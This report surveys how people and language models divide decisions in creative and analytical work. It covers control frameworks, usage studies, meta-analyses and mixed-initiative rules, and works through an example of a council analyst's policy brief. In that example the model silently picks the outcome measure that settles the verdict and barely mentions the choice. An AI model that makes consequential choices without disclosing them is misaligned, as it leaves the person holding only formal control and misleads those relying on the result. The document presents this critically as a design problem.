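# Sharing control between people and language models in creative and knowledge work

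## What it means for a person and a language model to share control

A person and a language model share control when they divide the decisions about a piece of work between them. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, computer code or data analysis on request. People use these models to write reports, build software, sketch designs and run statistics. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computer systems, were asking how to divide such decisions long before language models became common. The division is often hard to see from the outside, because a person can have the right to make every decision and still leave most of them to the model.

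Three other terms recur in this literature. In a co-creative system, a person and a model both contribute to one product, such as a text, program, design or analysis. Human in the loop is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person gives input, corrections or approval while an automated system works. It also covers work that isn't creative, such as a bank clerk confirming fraud alerts. In a mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the model may start the next step. A writing assistant that waits for each request is therefore co-creative and has a human in the loop, but is not mixed-initiative.

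Some authors use "shared control" more strictly. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) surveyed 55 systems, including power wheelchairs, surgical robots and video games, and reserved the term for cases in which a person and an AI steer the same system through a common interface. On their definition, a map application that suggests a destination does not share control of the car, because it does not steer. A language model that only suggests sentences would not share control either. The wider meaning is more useful for writing and analysis, since a suggestion can settle a decision even when the person formally makes it.

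### One round of work on a policy brief

Suppose an analyst at a city council has to write a two-page brief on a job-training scheme that the council might renew. The dataset covers people who took the course and a comparison group who did not. It records whether each person had a job after six months and what they earned after two years. The analyst works with a language model that can read the dataset, run statistics and draft text.

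The round begins with an instruction to use the data to write a brief on whether the scheme worked. This sets the topic but leaves much undecided. "Worked" could mean more people in jobs after six months, or higher earnings after two years. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a study of AI agents as data analysts, points out that a scientific question rarely determines a unique analysis. Someone has to decide what to measure, whom to include, which other variables to adjust for and how to model the data.

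The model then returns a full draft that uses employment after six months as the outcome measure, drops everyone with an incomplete record, and reports that people who took the course were more often in work. A model's lean is the option it favours when more than one is defensible, and here the model leans towards short-term employment. It did not ask about any of these choices, and the draft mentions the choice of outcome only in half a sentence on method.

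The analyst then evaluates the draft, checking that the figures add up and that councillors will follow the argument. This step can take a lot of time. Nesta, a British innovation foundation that has been testing coding agents as analysts, warns that wrong answers stated confidently may spread, and that validating findings takes longer for a team that has not explored the problem itself.

The analyst then corrects the model's work, telling it in writing to restore the people whose records lack only one field. This instruction is explicit feedback, a judgment given on purpose. The analyst also softens an overconfident sentence by hand and leaves the rest alone. Editing the one sentence and leaving the rest alone are both implicit feedback, which a system infers from behaviour such as accepting, editing, undoing or abandoning a suggestion. Implicit feedback is ambiguous because the analyst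 may have left a paragraph untouched after finding it satisfactory or after only skimming it.

The system's design determines what it keeps from this exchange. At a minimum, the correction stays in the conversation and shapes the next draft. If the system has no memory across conversations, the analyst will have to repeat the correction next week. Other systems store a note about the user's preferences, and some providers collect feedback to train later models for everyone. A stored note can generalise badly. The analyst softened one claim because one result was weak, but the system may record a general preference for cautious prose.

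### Autonomy, initiative and authority

The question of who controlled that round is too coarse. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers and observes that much research on co-creative systems equates control with autonomy or agency. It defines control more broadly, as "the power to determine, initiate, and direct the process of co-creation", and splits it into three dimensions.

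Autonomy is a party's ability to choose its own creative actions, which in practice means how much it does without input from the other. The model had a lot of autonomy when it picked the outcome measure and the sample. Initiative refers to who starts a step, and the analyst started every one. Authority refers to who has the final say. The analyst had this too, since nothing reaches the council without the analyst's approval.

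Each dimension runs from full human control to full AI control, with shared control in the middle, so any system can be placed as a point in a cube. A system can give the person control on one dimension and the AI control on another. Issak and colleagues describe a drawing program in which the AI has full initiative, because it offers ideas unprompted, and the person has full autonomy, because they may accept, modify or ignore those ideas. They contrast it with a storytelling program in which the person has full initiative, because they supply the theme, and the AI has full autonomy, because it writes the whole story and the person cannot adjust it afterwards.

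Two of the researchers tried out the framework by coding six existing systems, then settled their disagreements. They coded LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, and Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, as shared on all three dimensions. They coded ChatGPT as shared on autonomy, because it interprets a prompt in its own way, but as fully human on initiative, because it waits for the user, and on authority, because the user decides what to include. The system in the policy-brief example has the same profile. These codes are based on published descriptions of the systems, and a description of an interface can establish who may decide but not who actually did.

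Answering that second question requires records of actual work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces ideas in a team of a human, a lead agent called Team Lead and other agents, recording who proposed each idea and who decided on it. Team Lead made 53–58% of all decisions and the human 31–38%, but the human was the main judge of other participants' ideas. Of the ideas decided by someone other than their proposer, the human decided 51–55% and Team Lead 35–44%. In 52–62% of the human's decisions, the human used an idea or evidence from another participant, most often an idea from Team Lead. Most of this information would be absent from a log of only the human's approvals.

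A point in a cube also describes only a single moment, but control changes over time. The MOSAAIC team extended its framework in 2026 in "Control Is a Trajectory, Not a Point". Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld summarise the extension in *Gamification of Control in Co-Creativity through Design Cards* as 13 attributes on three levels. The micro level covers moment-to-moment capabilities and contains the original three dimensions. The meso level covers the continuing relation between person and system: friction (productive disagreement), evaluation, adaptability, and how far the AI acts as a partner. The macro level covers circumstances that change more slowly: time, creative phase, trust, context, purpose and ethics.

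In the example, the micro level concerns who chose the wording of a paragraph. At the meso level, the analyst objects to several drafts over an afternoon, and the later ones come closer to what the analyst wants. At the macro level, the analyst may come to trust the model over months and read less closely, so that control shifts although nobody has changed a setting. The extension is more useful as a list of things to examine than as a way to measure them. It draws on the views of people who design co-creative systems and leaves out artists and other users, a gap that Issak and colleagues acknowledge. The instruction sheet for their cards also defines "ethical AI" in the same words as "adaptability", presumably by mistake. Other work supports the basic claim that control shifts with the stage of work. In *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026) argue from three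 of their own design tools that the AI should sometimes act first and sometimes wait, depending on the creative stage and on whether the designer needs inspiration or a tool.

The Co-Creative Framework for Interaction Design (COFI), which Jeba Rezwana and Mary Lou Maher published in 2022, is older than MOSAAIC and complements it. COFI describes how an exchange works, while MOSAAIC describes who holds power in it. One half of COFI is about the collaborators and covers whether they take turns or work in parallel, whether they divide the task, whether they contribute according to a plan or spontaneously, and which channels they use to communicate. The other half is about the product and covers whether the AI generates, evaluates or defines ideas, and whether a contribution creates something new or extends, transforms or refines what is there. When Rezwana and Maher coded 92 systems built between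 1996 and 2021, they found that more than four in five gave the AI no way to communicate with the person except through the product. Chat has since opened such a channel, but Rezwana and Ford (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity*, still found effective communication lacking in many co-creative systems. This communication matters a great deal to the analyst, who can more easily contest the model's choice of employment over earnings if a note beside the draft discloses it.

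### How human feedback entered these systems

In interactive machine learning, which took shape in the early 2000s, a person labelled a few examples, looked at what the program made of them, and labelled more where it went wrong. The person giving the feedback was the person using the program, and saw its effect within minutes. Some creative systems worked in a similar way. Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016), in *Modes for Creative Human-Computer Collaboration*, describe programs that search for promising artefacts with a genetic algorithm, a method that varies and recombines candidates, and leave the judging to the user. They write one possible step of such divided work as

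cᵢ₊₁ = ⟨⟨R_c, T_c, E_h⟩⟩(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the current artefact, R the rules for what counts as valid, T the rules for moving from one artefact to the next, and E the rules for what counts as good. The subscripts mark the computer (c) and the human (h). The person's taste steers the search, but the person can judge only what the computer produces. Kantosalo and Toivonen call this arrangement task-divided co-creativity and contrast it with alternating co-creativity, in which the person and the computer take turns changing one artefact until it satisfies both.

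From 2017 onwards, researchers applied learning from human preferences to deep neural networks. This method reduced the person's job to picking the better of two outputs. A reward model, trained on many such judgments, then scores outputs in the person's place. This separated the roles of training the model and using it, which interactive machine learning had joined. The people who compared outputs were mostly hired raters, and users received a model already shaped by other people's judgments.

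Chat systems trained to follow instructions, which reached the general public with ChatGPT in 2022, let users say in ordinary language what they wanted and what was wrong with the answer, without having to label examples. But a correction usually changed only the conversation, not the underlying model.

With agents, people began to hand over whole tasks. In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line, although Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that the term has no agreed definition. The person sets a goal, answers occasional requests to approve an action, and inspects the result. In between, the person leaves many decisions to the agent, and in a data analysis the choice of outcome measure can easily be one of them. This way of working has spread quickly among programmers.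 Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Formal and effective control

In the earlier example, the analyst reads every paragraph of the brief, edits some and approves them all. The brief concludes that the scheme worked, because more people had jobs after six months. The analyst knows that the council set up the scheme to get people out of low-paid work, but never asks why the brief measures employment. The earnings column in the same file shows no difference after two years.

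This analyst had formal control, meaning the right and the means to decide, such as an approve button, an editable draft and the option of starting again. Effective control also requires that the person's own goals and judgment affect the result, and that the person notice and correct what goes against them. The analyst had effective control over the brief's tone and its handling of incomplete records, but only formal control over its verdict. Control should therefore be assessed for each decision that matters, because a single answer for the whole document would hide this difference.

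A person can have effective control without overruling the model. If the council had cared mainly about getting people into work quickly, an analyst who weighed both measures and kept employment would have been in effective control, and the text might have been identical. The finished brief is therefore poor evidence of who made which decisions.

Some classifications don't account for this. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) distinguishes no control, limited control and full control, and counts control as full when the person can remove or alter whatever the AI contributes. The analyst has full control by that standard, but seems closer to the review's example of limited control, in which a writing system offers five directions for a story and the writer can only pick one, so the AI sets the range of outcomes. The analyst is worse off in one respect, because the writer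 can at least see the options. Feeling in control is also not a reliable sign of having control. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that closes a person's hand by electrical stimulation to catch a falling ruler, and delays its response so that the person still feels in charge of the catch.

There is some evidence that choices of this kind determine what an analysis concludes. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares human research teams with coding agents. In Claude Code's runs, 15 analytic decisions explained only 0.2% of the variance in individual estimates but strongly predicted a run's overall conclusion. With only 20 runs, some of that fit may be due to chance. If the pattern holds, a reader who checks the numbers one at a time will learn little about why the analysis reached its conclusion. These choices also matter more as more people use AI. Introducing a survey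 of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises the possibility that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" will affect what society comes to believe about itself.

The analyst could have taken back the choice of outcome measure at the first step. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers under different labels, and the results for a supposed vaccine differed from those for alcohol or a neutral "exposure X". When the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and then which variables were measured only after the exposure, the vaccine results of the one model tested, GLM-5.2, moved closer to the others. Asking for earnings after two years in the instruction would probably have had a similar effect, but the analyst would have had to realise that the outcome measure was still undecided.

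## Deciding which decisions stay with the person

Dividing the work begins with a list of the decisions involved, because people can't assign a decision they haven't noticed. For the job-training brief, the list includes what "worked" means, how to treat incomplete records, which statistical model to use, and which headings to use. Before the language model starts, an analyst who can't think of every decision can ask it to name the choices it would have to make.

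The next step is to separate planning from execution. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions settle how to do it, such as what code to write and which commands to run. These definitions come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of sessions with the company's coding agent. As a first guess, the person should make the planning decisions and leave execution to the model.

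In data analysis that guess often fails, because some technical choices that look like execution change the answer. For example, if the people who struggled on the course are also the ones with gaps in their records, dropping incomplete records makes the scheme look better than it is. The analyst should therefore treat any execution decision as planning if another defensible choice could change the conclusion.

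A decision deserves more care when its stakes are high or it is hard to reverse. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, rate tasks on both, and on how large an audience the result affects. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study in which 20 students gave everyday tasks to an agent, the tasks also differed in how private they were. Privacy matters for the brief too, since the analyst can't take back people's earnings records after uploading them to an outside service.

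Ease of checking and relative knowledge help to settle who should decide. A wrong total could embarrass the council, but the analyst can recompute it in seconds. The model may know more about regression, while the analyst knows that the council wanted to get people out of low-paid work. Applied to the brief, the procedure gives something like this:

| Decision | Kind | Stakes | Can it be undone? | Ease of checking | Who knows more | Who decides |
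|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "worked" means | Planning | High, sets the verdict | Not once the council has voted | Hard to notice in a finished draft | Analyst | Analyst, before drafting |
| Which incomplete records to keep | Execution, treated as planning | Could change the result | Not once the council has voted | Easy, run it both ways | Analyst, who can find out why fields are empty | Analyst, before seeing either result |
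| Which variables to adjust for | Execution, treated as planning | Could change the result | Not once the council has voted | Hard without statistical training | Probably the model | Model proposes, a statistician approves |
| Code and calculations | Execution | High if wrong | Easy to rerun before the vote | Easy to recompute | Model | Model, with spot checks |
| Headings and layout | Execution | Low | Yes | At a glance | Either | Model |

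The choice of variables is hard to assign because the stakes are high, the analyst can't easily check the choice, and the model probably knows more than the analyst. An approve button would give the analyst little more than formal control, which is why the table includes a statistician. If the council doesn't have one, the analyst can at least ask the model for several defensible sets of variables and report how much the result changes between them.

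### What the standard schemes leave out

Designers can also start from a published scheme, and the oldest one still in use comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the person. In the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. One level higher, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time.

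Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that one system can have different levels of automation for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The model in the policy-brief example would rate high on the first two functions and low on the last, because the analyst sends the brief. They also proposed judging each level first by its effects on the person, such as workload and complacency, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The ten-level scale remains a reference point. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels for software work to ranges on that scale.

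This scheme suits work such as air traffic control, where nobody disputes the goal, but it has no obvious place for deciding what the goal is. In the brief, the choice between employment and earnings would probably fall under analysis, where a designer could comfortably set a high level of automation.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the division through the role it leaves to the user. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. To show this, they take one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the role:

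- An operator plans the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by summarising a document.
- A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences but can't edit the agent's output directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something to continue, such as a password or consent to a consequential action.
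- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off.

In the approver version of the example, the agent asks the user for login details and confirms that the report should be a casual, bullet-pointed document, but it chooses which datasets to download and analyse without asking. This is a weakness for the brief, because a similar agent would check the format with the council's analyst but choose the outcome measure itself. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential, and they leave open how to keep users from approving actions without properly reviewing them.

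Feng and colleagues' roles also describe how an agent works overall, whereas the table above gives the analyst different roles for different decisions, something like an operator for the outcome measure and an observer for the layout. They propose measuring an agent's level by finding the least user involvement it needs to pass a benchmark. This method suits tasks with a known right answer, but the question of what "worked" means has no such answer.

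Of the 62 papers in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, 28 describe systems that give the person no control, 16 limited control and 18 full control. One of the no-control systems is a drawing program in which the person and the AI both add lines and neither can erase any. This may suit improvisation, and low control is not always a fault. But the analyst would count as having full control of the brief, because the categories don't consider who made the main decisions. The review covers only artistic work published between 2015 and 2023, and excludes software development and academic writing, so its counts are weak evidence about tools for analysts.

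In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers and separated agency from control, which those categories do not. They define agency as intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal, and control as the concrete means of carrying out that intention. In their terms, the analyst with an editable draft had plenty of control but little agency over the verdict. They examine where agency lies, how it shifts and how finely the parties divide it, and they catalogue control mechanisms at the stages of input, action, output and feedback. Designers have many mechanisms to choose from here, but a catalogue of existing practice can't establish which decisions ought to stay with the person. The search required the word "agency", so it may have missed work that studies the same thing under another name, and the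 review excluded purely analytical tasks.

### How people divide decisions in practice

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI to each judge nine scenarios from a pool of 45. Respondents were more willing to automate travel and communication than health or professional tasks. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. Wheeler and colleagues therefore divide delegation into execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, and a person can hand over a different amount of each. Because respondents were judging imagined agents, records of use are a better guide to behaviour.

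The largest such record on agents is Anthropic's study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, but about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

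The study also used a classifier to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. Expertise in this sense does not require programming skill. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

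Users with more expertise got more work out of each prompt, about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. They also succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or above. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5–7%.

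This supports assigning decisions according to how well the person knows the subject, and suggests that a working knowledge brings most of the benefit. It also suggests that people can keep the planning and hand most of the execution to the model, at least in the short run, before any loss of skill makes the execution harder to judge.

However, the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. If Claude keeps correcting the user, the user may look inexpert and the session unsuccessful, so part of the gap could reflect how the session went rather than what the user knew at the start. Anthropic adds that experts' troubled sessions tend to involve harder problems than novices', which makes it difficult to compare how well the two groups recover. The study has no data on whether anyone went on to use the code. It also excluded runs in which Claude works from a single prompt, where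 people presumably make a smaller share of the decisions.

The 70% figure is also weaker evidence of control than it looks. It counts trivial and crucial decisions equally, so an analyst who chose the topic, length and audience but left the outcome measure to Claude would still have a high share of the planning. Transcripts show stated decisions more clearly than unstated ones. If Claude uses employment as the outcome measure without comment, the classifier has to detect a choice even though nobody mentioned an alternative. And when a user approves a plan that Claude proposed, it is debatable whose decision that was, particularly as even experts may follow the option an agent favors.

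Shao and colleagues, a Stanford team, studied ordinary chats instead of coding sessions. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic used its own analysis tool to apply them to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, sharing only aggregate results. Among conversations with a task to assess, 44% were consequential, meaning that the work affected outsiders, was hard to undo or had a large internal impact. A further 12% involved high-stakes work, such as contracts and regulatory filings. These results contrast with earlier research, which had suggested that people mostly delegate work for which they are less accountable. Anthropic (2026) summarises the combined figure as over half of Claude conversations, but about a third of conversations had no task, so the two groups make up about 37% of all conversations.

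The same study found that the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. The AI worked with little or no human input in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about making presentation decks and only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. Users seem to follow something like the allocation procedure, since they hand over most where they can specify the output well and catch errors easily. They follow it less closely when making requests, most of which were vague. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole output at once, the lowest level of task decomposition. The policy brief began this way, and an analyst who works like this never draws up the list of decisions. That conversation would probably still count as led by the person.

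People engaged more with the output as the stakes rose, but only up to a point. Users mainly reworked the output to fit their own context in 46% of conversations about the most trivial tasks, 60% of those about consequential tasks, and 52% of those about high-stakes tasks, where more users asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues first interpret this shift as closer scrutiny, then later in the same paper as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right, because someone who asks for an explanation may be testing the answer or simply accepting it.

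The labels may also be unreliable, because the team refined each question on only ten public conversations until the classifier's answers matched their own. Anthropic reports that some of its external partners' questions worked well on the public data but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The broad pattern is probably sound, but differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight.

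### When sharing beats leaving the work to one side

None of this shows that dividing the work produces better results than giving all of it to the person or all of it to the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, addressed that question by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, using a standardised difference called Hedges' g:

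g = J × (M_together − max(M_human, M_AI)) / s

Here M is the average performance in each condition, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a small correction for sample size. A positive g means synergy, in which the combination performs better than either party alone.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In the second comparison, g was −0.27 when participants chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and most of the AI systems were not generative.

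Relative ability mattered more than the type of task. Combining the human and the AI helped when the human was better alone (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying bird images, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

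Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract their results. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few studies tested AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. More capable models have therefore not produced synergy on average. The newer data also help explain the earlier contrast between deciding and creating. AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, but the two performed about equally well in creation tasks, which left people more to add.

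The 2026 analysis also gives some support to allocating decisions one by one. Results were better where people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned subtasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer finding is still exploratory, because the team tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Studies that divide labour may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the pipeline's human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage.

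This evidence suggests that the analyst shouldn't review everything. If the model is reliably better than the analyst at a step with a right answer, such as finding duplicate records, overruling it case by case may make the brief worse, and a spot check of the whole step is safer. This is probably more common now than in the pooled experiments, which mostly tested older models because studies had to pass peer review before inclusion. But all of these studies measure performance against a standard the researchers chose. An accuracy score can't establish whether a training scheme should aim to raise employment or earnings. The analyst should keep that decision, or take it to the councillors, because it depends on what the council wants the scheme to achieve.

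## Deciding when the model acts, asks or waits

Even when decisions are allocated in advance, the model may still need to choose during the work whether to act, ask or wait. Suppose the analyst leaves most of the wording to the model, then softens one overconfident sentence in the findings. The model could rewrite the rest of the findings in the same cautious tone, ask whether the analyst wants that, or wait for instructions. In a mixed-initiative system, this choice comes up after almost every edit.

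### A threshold for acting

The standard rule for this choice comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it filled in an appointment, asked first, or waited.

The rule compares expected utilities, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the person wants the action. Then

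EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system should act when the first is larger. To find the threshold, let b be the benefit of acting instead of waiting when the person wants the action, and c the harm of acting instead of waiting when they don't. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is positive when

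p > c / (b + c)

Suppose that in the policy brief, a wanted rewrite saves the analyst four minutes, an unwanted one takes six minutes to read and undo, and waiting neither saves nor loses time in either case. The threshold is 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6, so the model should rewrite the findings only if it is more than 60% sure that the analyst wants it to.

Horvitz adds asking the user as a third option. Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but brings a little less benefit than taking a wanted one without asking. Suppose a question takes half a minute of the analyst's time and establishes whether the action is wanted. The model then acts only after a yes, so asking is worth 4p − 0.5 minutes on average. This beats waiting when p is above 0.5 / 4, or about 0.13, and beats acting when p is below 1 − 0.5 / 6, or about 0.92.

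| Probability that the analyst wants the rewrite | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.1 | −5.0 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | Act |

*Average minutes saved by each choice.*

With these numbers, asking a quick question is the best choice for most values of p, including p = 0.8, where a system that couldn't ask would go ahead. This range narrows as questions take longer to answer, and asking would never be best if answering took the analyst more than 2.4 minutes.

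Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting also changes with the situation. It rises when the person is absorbed in something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the person is in a hurry, because waiting does more harm. LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves or just set the two thresholds. This let them influence when the program took the initiative without having to approve every step in advance.

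Even an action the user wants can come too early. Horvitz timed how long several users read a message before they turned to scheduling. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so he made LookOut delay its offers accordingly. The program could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A writing assistant could similarly mark sentences that seem overconfident instead of rewriting them.

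### When the estimates are wrong

Horvitz presents LookOut as an illustration and doesn't test whether people work better with the rule than without it. In practice, much depends on whether the probability and the values assigned to the outcomes are right. Suppose the model infers from the one softened sentence that the analyst generally prefers caution, and sets p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.5. It will then rewrite the findings, which loses the analyst a minute on average, when asking would have saved a minute and a half.

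Errors in the estimated losses can do more damage. The figure of six minutes assumes that the analyst notices an unwanted change and undoes it. If the rewrite weakens a well-supported finding and nobody notices, the council may vote based on the weakened version. Suppose this risk raises the true loss to the equivalent of an hour. Acting would then be better than asking only above p = 0.99, but a model still using the six-minute figure would act at p = 0.95. The loss from unnoticed errors is also the hardest to learn, since a person who misses an error gives no feedback about it.

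The example also assumes that the analyst answers the question correctly. If the analyst gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is best only when p is between about 0.26 and 0.84. Wrong answers are most likely when the analyst hasn't thought the matter through, which is often when a question is most needed.

Another problem is that a system can estimate p only for goals it has considered. LookOut considered only scheduling. A model that assumes "worked" means employment after six months will not estimate the probability that the analyst cares about earnings, so the rule will never trigger a question about earnings. For the few decisions that determine the verdict, a designer should probably require the model to ask, however confident it is.

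A system can improve its estimates by learning from how the person responds. Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Following*, built a story-writing system that learned which parts of a story its user wanted to leave to the AI. After the user had edited substantially, the system locked the text and either rewrote the first half, rewrote the second half or reviewed the whole. The user then rated both the kind of move and the resulting text as good or bad, and the system became more likely to repeat moves with good ratings. The researchers told the 39 participants to write the first half themselves. Participants recognised that the system was learning and were more satisfied with it than with a version that picked its moves at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and real writers may change their minds about what they want to delegate. The system also learned only what to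 do on its turn, since a fixed count of edits determined when that turn came.

### Mixing the two inputs

Engineers who build remotely operated robots have often avoided the choice between acting and waiting by letting the machine act in part. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) describe this as policy blending, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next movement:

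executed action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

Here U is the person's input, P is the movement the robot predicts the person wants, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The person steers alone at α = 0, and the robot steers alone at α = 1. Many older methods are special cases with different rules for setting α.

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight people to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects, with either timid or aggressive help. Timid help never took over completely, while aggressive help took over as soon as the robot's confidence passed a threshold. Aggressive help saved time on hard tasks when the robot had predicted the right object, and wasted time when it had predicted the wrong one. The researchers estimated that aggressive help would be faster overall only if the robot was wrong less than 16% of the time. This is roughly a measurement of Horvitz's threshold, with p at 0.84, but it is based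 on only eight people.

Speed didn't fully explain what people preferred. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, some users chose the slower, timid help because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion during aggressive help and thought they were in control when they weren't, which is harmless when the prediction is right. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

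Blending is still used. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots by demonstration, mixes a person's correction with the robot's own planned action, and the robot both executes the mixture and learns from it. But averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle. If the person steers left around it and the robot plans to go right, the average can lead straight into the obstacle.

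A safeguard that ignores human inputs that look unsafe can discard what the person knows. In one of Trautman's thought experiments, an operator hears that a lift is about to arrive and steers towards a crowd that will soon clear. The robot, which has no information about the lift, overrides the operator and gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. Trautman instead proposes considering several possible futures for the person, the robot and the surroundings together, and choosing the most probable combination.

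Averaging probably transfers even less well to text. Two steering angles can be averaged, but there is no midpoint between "the scheme raised employment" and "the scheme did not raise earnings". A program can mix two models' probabilities for the next word, but it can't do this with a person's input, because a person supplies only words. A model that tries to satisfy both readings of "worked" may write that the results were "broadly encouraging", which leaves unclear whether employment or earnings rose. In text, the practical equivalent of blending is to divide the passage or keep both versions visible, so that the analyst can see the disagreement and settle it.

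A related idea from robotics, choosing actions that help with several possible goals at once, transfers better. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) observed that systems that blend a person's control with a robot's usually wait to help until they can predict a single goal. When people used a robot arm to pick up a bite of food from a plate, such a system helped for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29 seconds to become confident enough to start. Their method instead begins with actions that suit many goals, such as turning the fork the right way and moving it towards all the bites. People finished both test tasks faster and with less joystick input, though they preferred the new method only for feeding, the harder task. A language model that doesn't know which of two outcomes the analyst cares about can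 likewise clean the data and compute both results before it asks.

### Learning the goal while helping

Assistance games extend this reasoning from single actions to a whole piece of work. They are two-player games in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players try to maximise as

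J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

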